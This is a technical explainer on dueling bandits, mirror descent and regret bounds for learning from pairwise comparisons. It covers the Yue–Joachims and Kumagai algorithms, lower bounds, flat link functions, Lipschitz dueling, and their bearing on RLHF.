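# Mirror descent for learning from pairwise trajectory preferences: regret guarantees and their relevance to RLHF

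## Learning from comparisons: duels, regret and mirror descent

A duelling bandit is a problem of repeated choice in which the only feedback is a comparison. In each round a learner, usually a computer program, picks two options and shows them to a judge, who says which is better but not by how much. Poor options count against the learner even while it is still finding out which ones are good. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler pulls one of several arms in each round and sees the payout, and researchers still call the options "arms".

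Yue and Joachims proposed the dueling bandits model for search engines in their 2009 paper *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Users' behaviour shows fairly reliably which of two result lists they preferred, even though they do not grade the results. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* gives a more general reason for using comparisons. Most people can say which of two dishes they liked better, although the taste of food, like the attractiveness of a product, has no natural scale.

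Chatbot developers now collect the same kind of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and the developers then train the model to produce responses like the winners. The theory of duels is relevant here because there are proofs that, with a family of update rules called mirror descent, the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed choice grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Those proofs rely on assumptions about the judge, the set of options and the feedback. Whether they apply to RLHF depends on which of those assumptions still hold.

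### Duels, utilities and the link function

In each round t = 1, …, T, the learner chooses a pair (i, j) from K options and observes 1 if i wins or 0 if j wins. Let q(i, j) be the probability that i wins. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) assumes that these probabilities are fixed, that outcomes are independent from round to round, and that q(i, j) = 1 − q(j, i), so the order of the options doesn't matter. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) also allows a setting in which an adversary may choose new probabilities in every round.

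The learner's job gets harder as q(i, j) approaches one half. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of independent bits is to stray far from its mean. It shows that if one option wins 60 per cent of the time, about 150 duels are enough for the majority of outcomes to favour that option with 95 per cent probability. If the option wins only 51 per cent of the time, the same guarantee takes about 15,000 duels.

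A bare table of probabilities also leaves a lot open. Duels between A and B carry no information about A against C, and the table may contain cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A (there are then several rival notions of a winner). A utility model does away with both troubles. It gives each option a a hidden number u(a), its utility, and assumes

P(a beats b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)).

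The function σ, called the link function, turns a difference in utility into a probability of winning. It increases with the difference and satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so two options of equal utility each win half the time. In *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, Kumagai (2017) uses a cost instead of a utility, which only reverses the sign of the difference, and lists three link functions that satisfy his assumptions: the logistic function, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and the linear function (1 + x)/2.

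With the logistic link, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the model is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice in RLHF. If one response has utility 2 and another has utility 1, the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.731. For the same gap, the Gaussian link gives a probability of about 0.841 and the linear link gives probability 1. For larger gaps, the linear link gives values above 1, which are not valid probabilities.

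The link can be derived from a model in which a judge perceives each utility with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. As Kumagai notes, the link is then the cumulative distribution function of the noise in the perceived difference. Choosing a link therefore means making a fairly strong assumption about how people make mistakes, one that real judges may not satisfy. Under Bradley–Terry, for example, if A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time and B beats C 73.1 per cent of the time, each utility gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88.1 per cent of the time.

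Even when the model is right, duels cannot reveal everything about the utilities. Win probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility changes none of them, and no number of duels can distinguish a set of excellent options from a set of dreadful ones. Large gaps are also hard to measure. A gap of 5 produces a win rate of 99.3 per cent and a gap of 6 produces 99.8 per cent, so telling them apart takes a great many duels.

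### Regret

Regret is the total shortfall of what the learner showed, measured against a stated benchmark, over T rounds. A duel puts two options on the table, and the usual definition charges for both. Let i\* be the best option, the one the learner ought to have been showing all along. In the form that Busa-Fekete and colleagues give, a duel between i and j costs

½ [ (q(i\*, i) − ½) + (q(i\*, j) − ½) ],

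which is the average margin by which the best option would have beaten the two on show. Regret is the sum of these costs.

For example, if options A, B and C have Bradley–Terry utilities 1, 0 and −1, A beats B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.881. A duel between B and C then has regret (0.231 + 0.381)/2, or about 0.31. A duel between A and B has regret of about 0.12 even though it includes the best option, and only a duel of A against itself has zero regret.

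But a duel of A against A gives no information, because its outcome is a fair coin toss whatever the utilities are. This is the biggest difference between duels and slot machines. A gambler who pulls the best arm incurs no regret and still learns a little more about that arm's payout, whereas a learner in a duelling problem can gain information only by showing at least one option that is not the best, and it incurs regret each time. A thousand duels between A and B add up to about 116 units of regret, even though every one of them includes the best option.

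Regret can also be defined by only one of the two options. Strong regret counts the shortfall of the worse option and weak regret that of the better, so comparing A with B adds no weak regret. Weak regret seems reasonable when the user keeps the better item and discards the other. Kumagai adds the two shortfalls, where Busa-Fekete and colleagues average them, and scores each option by its lowest probability of winning against any rival. Another approach is to drop regret and count comparisons until the learner names a winner, so a duel between two terrible options counts the same as one between two good ones.

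Many algorithms in this field explore first and then commit. Over a run of T rounds, they compare options until they have identified the best one with probability at least 1 − 1/T, then pit that option against itself for the remaining rounds. A wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret in each of at most T rounds, but it happens with probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. Nearly all the regret therefore comes from exploration. This approach requires the learner to know T in advance and the judge's preferences to stay fixed.

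An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. Most bounds in this field are of order √T. Ignoring constants, that is a total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, or an average of 0.01 and 0.001 per round. The guarantee is relative to the benchmark, so if all the available options are bad, a learner with vanishing regret ends up choosing the least bad one.

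### The mirror-descent update

It helps to start with a setting where the learner gets far more information than in a duel. In round t, the learner picks a point xₜ from a convex set V (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points). It sees the full convex loss function ℓₜ only after picking xₜ, and incurs the loss ℓₜ(xₜ). Its regret against a fixed point u is the sum over rounds of ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u). The losses need not be random or similar across rounds.

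Mirror descent goes back to Nemirovski and Yudin, and Zinkevich adapted ordinary gradient descent to the round-by-round setting, as *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization* (2012) recounts. The derivation here follows the textbook by Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*. It begins from the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents. If gₜ is the gradient of ℓₜ at xₜ, then

ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩,

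where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. So a learner that keeps the right-hand side small on every round has small regret, and it can treat each loss as if it were linear. Orabona is insistent that this inequality is the reason why the method works, and that the popular picture of a gradient pointing towards the minimum is not. Where a convex function has a kink, a step against one of its subgradients (the substitute for a gradient at a kink) can increase the function.

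Minimizing the linear approximation by itself would be reckless. It would send the learner to the edge of V, or to infinity if V has no edge, on the strength of one round. Mirror descent therefore adds a charge for moving:

xₜ₊₁ = the x in V that minimizes ⟨gₜ, x⟩ + (1/η) B(x; xₜ).

The number η > 0 is the step size. A small η makes movement expensive and the learner sluggish. B is a Bregman divergence, which comes from a strictly convex function ψ, the regularizer:

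B(x; y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩.

B(x; y) is the height of ψ above its tangent at y, measured at x. It is never negative and is zero only at x = y, so it behaves like a distance, although B(x; y) and B(y; x) generally differ.

With ψ(x) = ½‖x‖², where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the divergence is ½‖x − y‖² and the update is gradient descent. The learner moves to xₜ − ηgₜ, then to the nearest point of V if that step has left the set. For other choices of ψ, the learner takes the step in different coordinates. It maps xₜ through the mirror map ∇ψ, takes an ordinary gradient step, and maps the result back. If no constraint is active, the new point therefore satisfies ∇ψ(xₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(xₜ) − ηgₜ.

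### Why the regret is of order √T

The proof is short, and most of the later results are proved by variations on it. It uses one property of ψ, strong convexity, which means that B(x; y) ≥ (λ/2)‖x − y‖² for some λ > 0 and some norm. The dual norm ‖g‖∗ is the largest value that ⟨g, x⟩ takes over vectors x with ‖x‖ = 1.

Since xₜ₊₁ minimizes the update's objective over V, a small move from xₜ₊₁ towards any other point u of V cannot lower that objective. In symbols,

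⟨ηgₜ + ∇ψ(xₜ₊₁) − ∇ψ(xₜ), u − xₜ₊₁⟩ ≥ 0.

Rearranging, and writing the ∇ψ terms as divergences (an identity that one can check by expanding the definition), gives

η⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ ≤ B(u; xₜ) − B(u; xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ₊₁; xₜ) + η⟨gₜ, xₜ − xₜ₊₁⟩.

Let r be the distance ‖xₜ − xₜ₊₁‖ that the learner moved. By strong convexity and the definition of the dual norm, the last two terms together come to at most η‖gₜ‖∗r − (λ/2)r². This is a downward parabola in r, and its peak is η²‖gₜ‖∗²/(2λ). So a round in which the learner does much worse than u is also a round in which it moves closer to u, up to a small error. Now sum over all the rounds. Each B(u; xₜ₊₁) cancels against the same quantity in the next round, only the starting divergence survives, and dividing by η leaves

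Regret against u ≤ B(u; x₁)/η + (η/2λ) Σ ‖gₜ‖∗².

The divergence term measures how far the starting point x₁ is from u, and the gradient term accumulates from the updates made each round. Increasing the step size η shrinks the divergence term but enlarges the gradient term. If B(u; x₁) ≤ D and ‖gₜ‖∗ ≤ L in every round, choosing η = √(2λD/(L²T)) minimizes the resulting bound, which becomes L√(2DT/λ).

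The proof does not use probability, so the bound holds even for the worst possible sequence of losses. The √T rate cannot be improved in general, because for any algorithm some sequence of linear losses forces regret of that order. The proof does require convex losses, for the tangent inequality in its first step, and an accurate gradient in every round, and neither is guaranteed when learning from duels.

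### Exponential weights

Suppose the learner chooses from K actions instead of from V, and each action has its own loss in every round. If there are two actions and the learner picks by a deterministic rule, an adversary who knows the rule can give a loss of 1 to the action the learner is about to pick and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner's total loss is T, while the better action's is at most T/2. To prevent this, the learner draws its action from a probability distribution x, and the adversary must set the losses before the draw. The expected loss is ⟨g, x⟩, where g is the vector of losses. It is linear in x, and the set of all distributions is convex, so mirror descent applies.

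The regularizer that fits distributions best is negative entropy, ψ(x) = Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ. Its Bregman divergence between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/yᵢ), and the minimization in the update has an explicit solution:

new xᵢ = xᵢ e^(−ηgᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(−ηgⱼ).

The rule shrinks each action's probability by a factor that depends on that action's loss, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It is called exponential weights or exponentiated gradient.

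Suppose exponential weights starts with probability 1/3 on each of three actions, uses a step size of 0.5, and observes losses of 0, 0.5 and 1. The three factors are e⁰ = 1, e^(−0.25) = 0.779 and e^(−0.5) = 0.607. Dividing each by their sum, 2.385, gives new probabilities of 0.419, 0.327 and 0.254. If the next round brings losses of 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities become 0.305, 0.391 and 0.305. The first and third actions are equally likely again because each has now lost 1 in total. With a constant step size and an even start, exponential weights depends on the past only through each action's cumulative loss.

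Negative entropy is strongly convex with λ = 1 when distance is measured by the sum of absolute differences, and the dual norm is then the largest loss in absolute value. If the learner starts from the uniform distribution, the divergence to any u is at most ln K. With losses no larger than L, the tuned regret bound is L√(2T ln K), which is about 148 for K = 3, T = 10,000 and L = 1. The learner's expected total loss is therefore at most about 148 more than that of the best single action in hindsight, or about 0.015 more per round, when the total loss could be as high as 10,000. The step size that achieves this bound is also about 0.015. The worked example used 0.5 to make the movement visible.

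Because this bound depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, going from 3 actions to 1,000 raises it only from 148 to 372. Gradient descent with the Euclidean regularizer also works on distributions, and Orabona bounds its regret by 2L₂√T, where L₂ limits the Euclidean length of the loss vector. If all 1,000 losses can be as large as 1, that length can reach √1000, and the bound is about 6,300. When only a few actions have a nonzero loss in any round, gradient descent can have the smaller bound, so choosing a regularizer partly involves guessing what the losses will look like.

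In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, an analysis of learning from an expert's demonstrations, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) still use the step size just derived, apart from a factor of √2. Their step size is √(ln A/(N Q²)), for A actions, N iterations and values of at most Q.

### When the feedback is one bit

So far the learner has seen the loss of every action, but a gambler sees only the payout of the arm he pulled. The standard approach in this setting is to estimate the full loss vector. If the learner draws action i with probability xᵢ and sees its loss gᵢ, the estimate is gᵢ/xᵢ in position i and zero everywhere else. This estimate is far off in any single round. In the example above, drawing the third action when it has probability 0.254 and loss 1 gives the vector (0, 0, 3.9). But the learner draws action i with probability xᵢ, which cancels the division by xᵢ, so the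 estimate equals the true loss vector on average. That is enough for mirror descent because the regret side of its bound is linear in the gradient.

Using estimates increases the gradient term of the bound, which contains squares. The expected square of the estimate in position i is gᵢ²/xᵢ, which becomes very large for actions that the learner rarely takes. A sharper version of the entropy bound, valid for non-negative losses, weights each square by xᵢ. This cancels the xᵢ in the denominator, but the sum over K actions remains. The bound therefore grows from √(2T ln K) to √(2TK ln K), which for three actions and 10,000 rounds means 257 instead of 148. For 1,000 actions it is about 11,800, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound gives no guarantee at that horizon.

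In a duel the learner sees only which of two options won, not the loss of either, and must estimate a gradient from that. Suppose the options lie on a line and the learner is at x. It picks left or right with equal probability and compares x with the point a distance δ away on that side. If the shifted point wins, the estimate is zero. If it loses, the estimate is 1/δ for a shift to the right and −1/δ for a shift to the left. The average estimate is the probability that the right point loses minus the probability that the left point loses, divided by 2δ, which is the slope of the losing probability around x. Kumagai uses the many-dimensional version, which picks a random direction instead of left or right, and passes the estimate to a mirror-descent step.

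The signal is faint compared with the noise. For example, with a logistic link, a loss that rises with slope 1 and δ = 0.1, the slope to be estimated is about 0.25, while each estimate is 0, 10 or −10. A larger δ reduces the noise, but it also biases the slope estimate and makes the learner show worse options, which adds to its regret. Methods that observe the loss at both points do much better. Kumagai explains that these methods don't work for duels because they depend on the size of the difference between the two losses, and a duel gives only one bit about it.

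Averaging also leaves another difficulty unresolved. The estimated slope is that of the probability of losing, which is the link function applied to the cost. When the link is S-shaped, this probability may not be convex even if the cost is, and then the tangent inequality used at the start of the proof no longer follows automatically.

### From duels to RLHF

RLHF in its usual form runs in stages. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions to some degree, the reference policy. They sample two or more responses to each of many prompts and ask people which they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to a prompt and a response, so that under the Bradley–Terry formula its numbers make the recorded choices likely. Finally they train the language model to produce responses with high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away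 from the reference policy:

maximize the average of r(prompt, response) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, which is used because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

These terms carry over to RLHF fairly easily. The prompt is the context, which the learner sees before choosing. The response is the action, the human annotator is the judge, and the reward is an estimate of the utility. The language model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions in each situation. When people compare whole conversations, they judge trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a user's multi-round conversation with a chatbot as an example of a process that runs for several steps and then ends.

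The size of the action set translates less well. A response of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 10⁴⁷⁰ possibilities. The full-information bound for exponential weights is almost acceptable even at this size, because it depends on the logarithm of this number, which is only about 1,080. Over a million rounds, the average shortfall would be at most 0.047. But nobody can store or update 10⁴⁷⁰ weights. Viano and colleagues call exponential-weights-type updates over complete responses intractable, and their own algorithm works token by token. With feedback only on the sampled responses, the factor √K also makes the bound useless. A useful guarantee for a language model must therefore assume some structure that connects one response to another, as a reward model does.

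The KL penalty in RLHF is the Bregman divergence of negative entropy, which mirror descent can also use, and its closed-form solution is an exponential reweighting of the reference policy. Mirror descent measures the divergence from the previous iterate, so over many rounds the policy can move as far as the losses push it. The RLHF penalty instead measures the divergence from a fixed starting model, so its optimum trades off reward against closeness to that model. A policy that reaches this optimum exactly can still fall short of the response people like best.

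## Duels over continuous choices: from gradient descent in 2009 to mirror descent in 2017

A search engine may rank pages with a scoring function that has hundreds of adjustable weights. Each setting of the weights is an option, so there are infinitely many and no learner can try them all. The learner needs an assumption that lets it use a duel between two settings to infer something about nearby ones. Yue and Joachims assumed that utility is a strictly concave function of the weights, which means that it has a single peak and a search can't get stuck on a lower one. Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, searches for the peak using only wins and losses.

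### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

The learner keeps a point w in a convex set, which lies inside a d-dimensional ball of radius R. In each round it draws a random unit vector u and asks the judge to compare w with w + δu. If the perturbed point wins, the learner moves to w + γu, and otherwise it stays at w. Whenever a point falls outside the set, the learner uses the nearest point in the set.

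Uphill directions win slightly more than half their duels and downhill directions slightly less, so the average move is uphill. Apart from the random directions, the method is mirror descent with the Euclidean regularizer. The learner tests points much further away than it moves. For a million duels over a ten-dimensional unit ball, with a logistic link and a utility whose slope is at most 1, the theorem sets the test distance δ to about 0.08 and the step size γ to 0.001.

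The expected regret, adding the shortfalls of both options shown, is at most

2λ_T T^(3/4) √(26RdL),

where L limits how fast the win probability changes as either option moves, and λ_T is a factor that falls towards 1 as T grows. The exponent 3/4 comes from a compromise over δ. Apart from λ_T, the proof arrives at

2Rd√T/δ + 13δLT.

The term with δ in the denominator comes from noise, since a gradient estimate made from one bit can have norm as large as d/δ. The other term comes from the bias and extra regret, which grow with δ. With δ proportional to T^(−1/4), both terms are of order T^(3/4).

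The S-shaped link can break convexity, but Yue and Joachims noticed that a challenger's probability of losing to the current point is still convex over the options at least as good as that point, since these lie on the convex half of the S. Averaging over a small ball around w includes some worse options, so the averaged function is only "almost convex". The tangent inequality still holds if one multiplies its right-hand side by a factor slightly above 1 and adds an error proportional to δ.

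The theorem's assumptions are fairly light. The utility must be strictly concave and differentiable, with bounded slope. The link function must be symmetric, with its only inflection point at zero and a slope that changes at a bounded rate. The theorem does not require any minimum curvature at the utility's peak.

Yue and Joachims also tested the algorithm where some of the assumptions fail. They simulated users on a Microsoft web-search dataset with 1,000 training queries and 367 features per document, and scored rankings by NDCG@10, a standard measure of the top ten results on which 1 is perfect. This score jumps when two documents swap places, so it is neither concave nor continuous in the weights. After ten million comparisons, the algorithm reached about 0.596, compared with 0.612 for a ranking support vector machine trained on document-level labels. This result is encouraging, although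 every simulated user had the same preferences.

### Kumagai's algorithm

Kumagai reduced the exponent from 3/4 to 1/2, up to a logarithmic factor, by assuming more about the cost f (utility with its sign reversed). The cost is twice continuously differentiable with slope at most L. It is also α-strongly convex and β-smooth, meaning that its curvature in every direction is between α and β. The cost is the same in every duel, whereas later work considers losses that change each round. The link is three times differentiable, and its slope is positive and does not increase as the cost difference grows from zero.

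If the best option lies on the edge of the set, any learner that explores by perturbation will keep choosing points outside the set when it is near that option. Staying a distance δ away from the edge avoids this but adds regret proportional to δ in every round. With δ of order T^(−1/4), this added regret totals order T^(3/4) again.

Kumagai therefore used a self-concordant barrier as the regularizer, which is a convex function ψ that grows without bound near the edge of the set and whose third derivative along any direction h is at most 2(hᵀ∇²ψ h)^(3/2) in absolute value. This bound keeps the curvature nearly constant over any step h for which hᵀ∇²ψ h is small. A parameter ν limits the slope: |∇ψᵀh| ≤ √ν (hᵀ∇²ψ h)^(1/2).

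Barriers of this kind have a very convenient property. Around any interior point a, the points a′ that satisfy

(a′ − a)ᵀ ∇²ψ(a) (a′ − a) ≤ 1

form an ellipsoid, the Dikin ellipsoid, which always lies inside the set. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, one can take ψ(x) = −ln x − ln(1 − x). At x = 0.5 its second derivative is 8, so the ellipsoid extends 1/√8 = 0.354 to each side, from 0.146 to 0.854. At x = 0.1 it extends just under 0.1, and at x = 0.01 just under 0.01. The learner can explore widely in the middle and still never step over the edge. In several dimensions it can also take long steps parallel to a nearby edge while taking short ones towards it.

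The algorithm starts at the minimum of ψ. In round t it adds quadratic terms to the barrier:

ψₜ(a) = ψ(a) + (λη/2) Σ ‖a − aᵢ‖² + μ‖a‖²,

where the sum runs over the points a₁, …, aₜ visited so far and λ and μ are tuning constants. Let Hₜ be the matrix of second derivatives of ψₜ at aₜ. The learner draws a random unit vector uₜ and duels aₜ against a point on the surface of the ellipsoid,

a′ₜ = aₜ + Hₜ^(−1/2) uₜ.

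Let Fₜ be 1 if the current point aₜ wins and 0 if it loses. The gradient estimate and the mirror step are

ĝₜ = d Fₜ Hₜ^(1/2) uₜ,

∇ψₜ(aₜ₊₁) = ∇ψₜ(aₜ) − η ĝₜ.

The learner moves away from the challenger when the current point wins and stays put when it loses. The learner doesn't need to store its whole history, because the derivatives of ψₜ depend on past points only through their sum.

Kumagai's printed algorithm defines the bit the opposite way, as 1 when the perturbed point wins. This looks like a slip, because the estimate would then average to minus the gradient, and the mirror step, which subtracts the estimate, would move the learner towards higher cost. With Fₜ as defined here, the estimate points towards higher cost and Kumagai's lemma about it holds as stated. Yue and Joachims's 2009 proof also uses a bit that records a win for the perturbed point, but it includes the minus sign.

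### The proof of the √(T log T) bound

The proof follows the function

Pₜ(a) = σ(f(a) − f(aₜ)),

the probability that the current point beats a. It equals ½ at aₜ and is smallest at the best option a\*. The current point's shortfall in round t is therefore Pₜ(aₜ) − Pₜ(a\*). The perturbed point has nearly the same shortfall on average. Because uₜ and −uₜ are equally likely, the slope of f cancels and only its curvature contributes, so the extra regret is proportional to the square of the exploration distance.

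Next comes convexity. The matrix of second derivatives of Pₜ is

σ′ ∇²f + σ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ,

with σ′ and σ″ taken at f(a) − f(aₜ). On the straight line from aₜ to a\*, the cost never exceeds f(aₜ), so the difference is negative or zero. There the link is on its convex half and σ″ ≥ 0. If l₀ is the smallest slope of the link over the possible cost differences, the first term gives a curvature of at least l₀α. Slightly off the line σ″ can turn negative, but only in proportion to the distance. Kumagai chooses μ large enough to keep the ellipsoid in the region where Pₜ still has curvature of at least l₀α/2. The function may fail to be convex elsewhere, but the proof never uses it there.

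The gradient estimate is unbiased for a slightly different function, P̂ₜ, which is the average of Pₜ over the ellipsoid. By Stokes' theorem, averaging a function times the outward direction over the surface of a ball gives the gradient of its average over the inside, up to a constant. Stretching the ball into an ellipsoid brings in the matrix Hₜ^(1/2), hence

E[ĝₜ | aₜ] = ∇P̂ₜ(aₜ).

Smoothness keeps the gap between P̂ₜ and Pₜ proportional to the squared exploration distance. That distance is at most 1/√(ληt), so the squared distances over T rounds sum to at most a constant multiple of (log T)/(λη).

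The rest of the proof is the mirror-descent argument with two changes. In the basic proof, the regularizer stays the same, so the divergences cancel from one round to the next. Here ψₜ gains a new quadratic in each round, which leaves an extra (λη/2)‖a − aₜ‖², where a is the comparison point. Strong convexity supplies −(l₀αη/4)‖a − aₜ‖² in the same round, which is enough to cancel the extra term because λ ≤ l₀α/2.

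The other change concerns the size of the estimate. Measured in the ordinary way, ĝₜ gets longer as the learner explores more closely, just as in 2009. The bound measures it relative to the regularizer's curvature, however, and

ĝₜᵀ Hₜ⁻¹ ĝₜ = d² Fₜ ≤ d².

Halving the exploration distance doubles the estimate and quadruples the curvature that limits the step, so the exploration distance cancels. Each round then adds at most 4d²η² to the sum of divergences.

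The starting divergence needs some care because the barrier is infinite at the edge, where a\* may lie. Kumagai compares the learner with a point shifted from a\* towards the starting point by a fraction 1/T of the way. This changes the total regret by only a constant, and the barrier at the shifted point exceeds its minimum by at most ν log T. Putting everything together,

regret ≤ 2C (log T)/η + 8d²ηT + constant,

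where C = ν + (B₂L² + (L + 1)L₀β)/(2λ), and L₀ and B₂ are the largest values of σ′ and |σ″|. The step size η = (1/2d)√(C log T/T) makes this 8d√(CT log T) plus a constant. Kumagai's theorem has 4d where the last line of his own proof gives 8d, which does not affect the rate.

By the end of the run, the guaranteed exploration distance is of order T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, the same order as δ in 2009. The 2017 bound is better because the error in each round is proportional to the square of this distance rather than to the distance itself. Over T rounds, errors of order T^(−1/4) add up to order T^(3/4), while errors of order T^(−1/2) add up to order √T.

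A better rate is not a better guarantee at every horizon, though. Suppose the options form a unit ball in ten dimensions, the link is logistic and the cost is ¼‖a − c‖² for some unknown c in the ball. With a barrier whose ν is 1, the two bounds give approximately these values for the average regret per round:

| Duels | 2009 bound | 2017 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 100 million | 0.16 | 0.073 |
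| 10 billion | 0.051 | 0.008 |

No learner can lose more than about 0.46 per round in this problem, so neither bound guarantees anything after a million duels. A run may do much better than its bound, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

### How the assumptions enter

Strong convexity matters most because it keeps Pₜ convex near the line to the optimum despite the S-shaped link, and it cancels the quadratic terms that Kumagai adds to the regularizer. Smoothness makes the exploration error a multiple of the squared distance rather than of the distance.

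The barrier is needed when the best option may lie at or near the edge of the set. A reviewer of Kumagai's paper asked whether the 2009 analysis could be extended by adding "an appropriate proximal operator", that is, a different update step. Something close to that should work if the best option lies well inside the set. Ordinary gradient steps that shrink like 1/t also achieve regret of about √T under strong convexity and smoothness, by much the same balancing of terms.

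The link's slope is at least l₀, a positive constant, so a difference in cost affects the outcomes of duels. But l₀ can be very small. For a logistic link, the smallest slope is 0.197 if costs differ by at most 1, 0.0066 if they differ by up to 5, and 0.000045 if they differ by up to 10. Since λ can be at most l₀α/2, the constant C grows like 1/l₀, and a wide range of costs can make the bound useless at any realistic horizon.

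To set η, λ and μ, the learner must also know T, l₀, α and several other constants, which are not given in practice. The bound holds only for expected regret. Kumagai left open whether a version holds with high probability, and whether any bound can be proved without strong convexity and smoothness.

### A matching lower bound

No algorithm can improve much on the √T rate under these assumptions. Kumagai's lower bound takes a unit ball as the set of options and a Gaussian link with variance 2. For any algorithm and any T, there is a smooth and strongly convex cost for which the algorithm's final choice has an expected excess cost of at least

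0.004 · min{1, d/√(2T)}.

The argument simulates duels using noisy cost values. Suppose an algorithm can query a single point and receive its true cost plus standard Gaussian noise. It can then produce a duel with exactly the Gaussian link by querying two points and reporting which value is lower. T duels are therefore no more informative than 2T noisy values, and Shamir proved in 2013 a limit on how well any algorithm can do with such values.

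Kumagai shows that regret in cost lies between the duelling regret divided by L₀ and the duelling regret divided by l₀. By convexity, the average of all the points shown has an expected excess cost of at most the cost regret divided by 2T. For his algorithm, this excess is therefore at most a multiple of d√(log T/T), which matches the lower bound's dependence on T up to a logarithmic factor. The dependence on dimension matches only when ν doesn't grow with d. For a cube or a simplex, ν is often of order d, and the upper bound is then larger by a factor of √d.

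So compressing two noisy values into one bit hardly changes the rate. Noise makes a much bigger difference. Kumagai recounts that Agarwal and others had obtained regret of order log T for strongly convex costs using exact values at two points per round.

### Flat link functions

The logistic, Gaussian and linear links all have a positive slope at zero, so when two options are nearly equal, the better one wins slightly more than half the time, by a margin proportional to the difference. Real judges might be less sensitive and choose at random when the difference is small. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, worked out how this affects the number of duels needed.

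A transfer function ρ describes the judge. It is the probability of one outcome minus the probability of the other, so σ = (1 + ρ)/2. The exponent p is the lowest power in the series expansion of ρ around zero, and the three usual links have p = 1. If ρ(x) = x³, then p = 3, and an option that is better by 0.1 wins 50.05 per cent of its duels, compared with 55 per cent if ρ(x) = x. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 duels are enough to pick the better option with 95 per cent probability when ρ(x) = x, while the same guarantee takes about six million when ρ(x) = x³.

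In the algorithm that Saha and colleagues describe in the 2022 preprint of the paper, the learner runs a duel between two points on opposite sides of the current one, w + γu and w − γu, and moves a fixed distance towards the winner. With a general ρ, the learner cannot recover the gradient of the cost. Its average move follows the direction of the gradient, but the length of that average move is proportional to the pth power of the gradient's length. When p = 3, halving the gradient reduces the average move to an eighth, so progress slows badly near the optimum.

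The algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−4p) duels to get within ε of the lowest cost if the cost is smooth and convex. If the cost is also strongly convex, restarting from each improved point with smaller steps reduces this to about ε^(−2p). Ignoring constants, the strongly convex case with ε = 0.1 takes 100 duels when p = 1 and a million when p = 3. A lower bound by Jamieson and others (2012) shows that ε^(−2p) is the best possible rate for pure-power transfer functions. For linear and sigmoid transfer functions, the preprint also improves the smooth convex rate from ε^(−4) to ε^(−3).

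When p = 0, the judge always picks the option with the lower function value. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) had studied this kind of feedback earlier in *Dueling Convex Optimization*, where only about log(1/ε) duels suffice for a smooth, strongly convex function.

How much a flat link matters depends on how the learner is scored. An option whose cost is ε too high loses to the best one by a margin of only about ε^p, and ε^(−2p) is that margin to the power −2. A learner scored on win rates, as in duelling regret, therefore has no worse an exponent. A learner scored on cost needs the extra duels because the judge can barely tell such an option from the best one.

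These results drop some of Kumagai's assumptions, which Saha and colleagues consider too restrictive for real preferences. The learner doesn't need to know ρ, but it must know p and two constants that describe ρ near zero. The rates measure the number of duels, not the quality of the options shown along the way. For costs that are merely convex, the preprint's theorem guarantees only that some point along the path is within ε of the optimum. The learner never sees costs, so it has no direct way to tell which point that is.

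### Duels without convexity

All these methods rely on convexity to turn local comparisons into progress towards a global optimum. If the utility has several peaks, a learner that only follows slopes can stop at one that isn't the highest. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, assume only that the utility is Lipschitz, meaning that the utilities of two options differ by no more than the distance between the options. The options are the points of the cube [0, 1]^d, and the distance between two of them is the largest difference in any coordinate.

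The ARC-DUELLI algorithm searches by elimination. It divides the cube into smaller cubes, samples random options from each, and discards the cubes that do badly. Because a win rate depends on the opponent, every option sampled in a stage duels against the same reference option, which makes the cubes comparable. The algorithm keeps a cube if its win rate is close enough to the best cube's rate from the previous stage, then splits it into 2^d smaller cubes. The next reference option comes from the best of the smallest cubes.

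The regret is of order

T^((d_z + 1)/(d_z + 2)),

up to logarithms, where d_z is the zooming dimension. It measures how many near-optimal options there are: balls of radius ε can cover the set of options that lose to the best one by a margin of at most ε, and the number of balls needed grows no faster than ε^(−d_z). If utility falls away from a single peak at a steady rate, like a cone, d_z is 0 and the regret is of order √T. If the peak is rounded, the near-optimal region has a radius of about √ε, so d_z is d/2. In ten dimensions that gives T^(6/7). Kumagai's assumptions allow exactly such a rounded peak and yield √(T log T), so dropping convexity raises the regret over a million duels from the order of thousands to about 140,000, ignoring constants.

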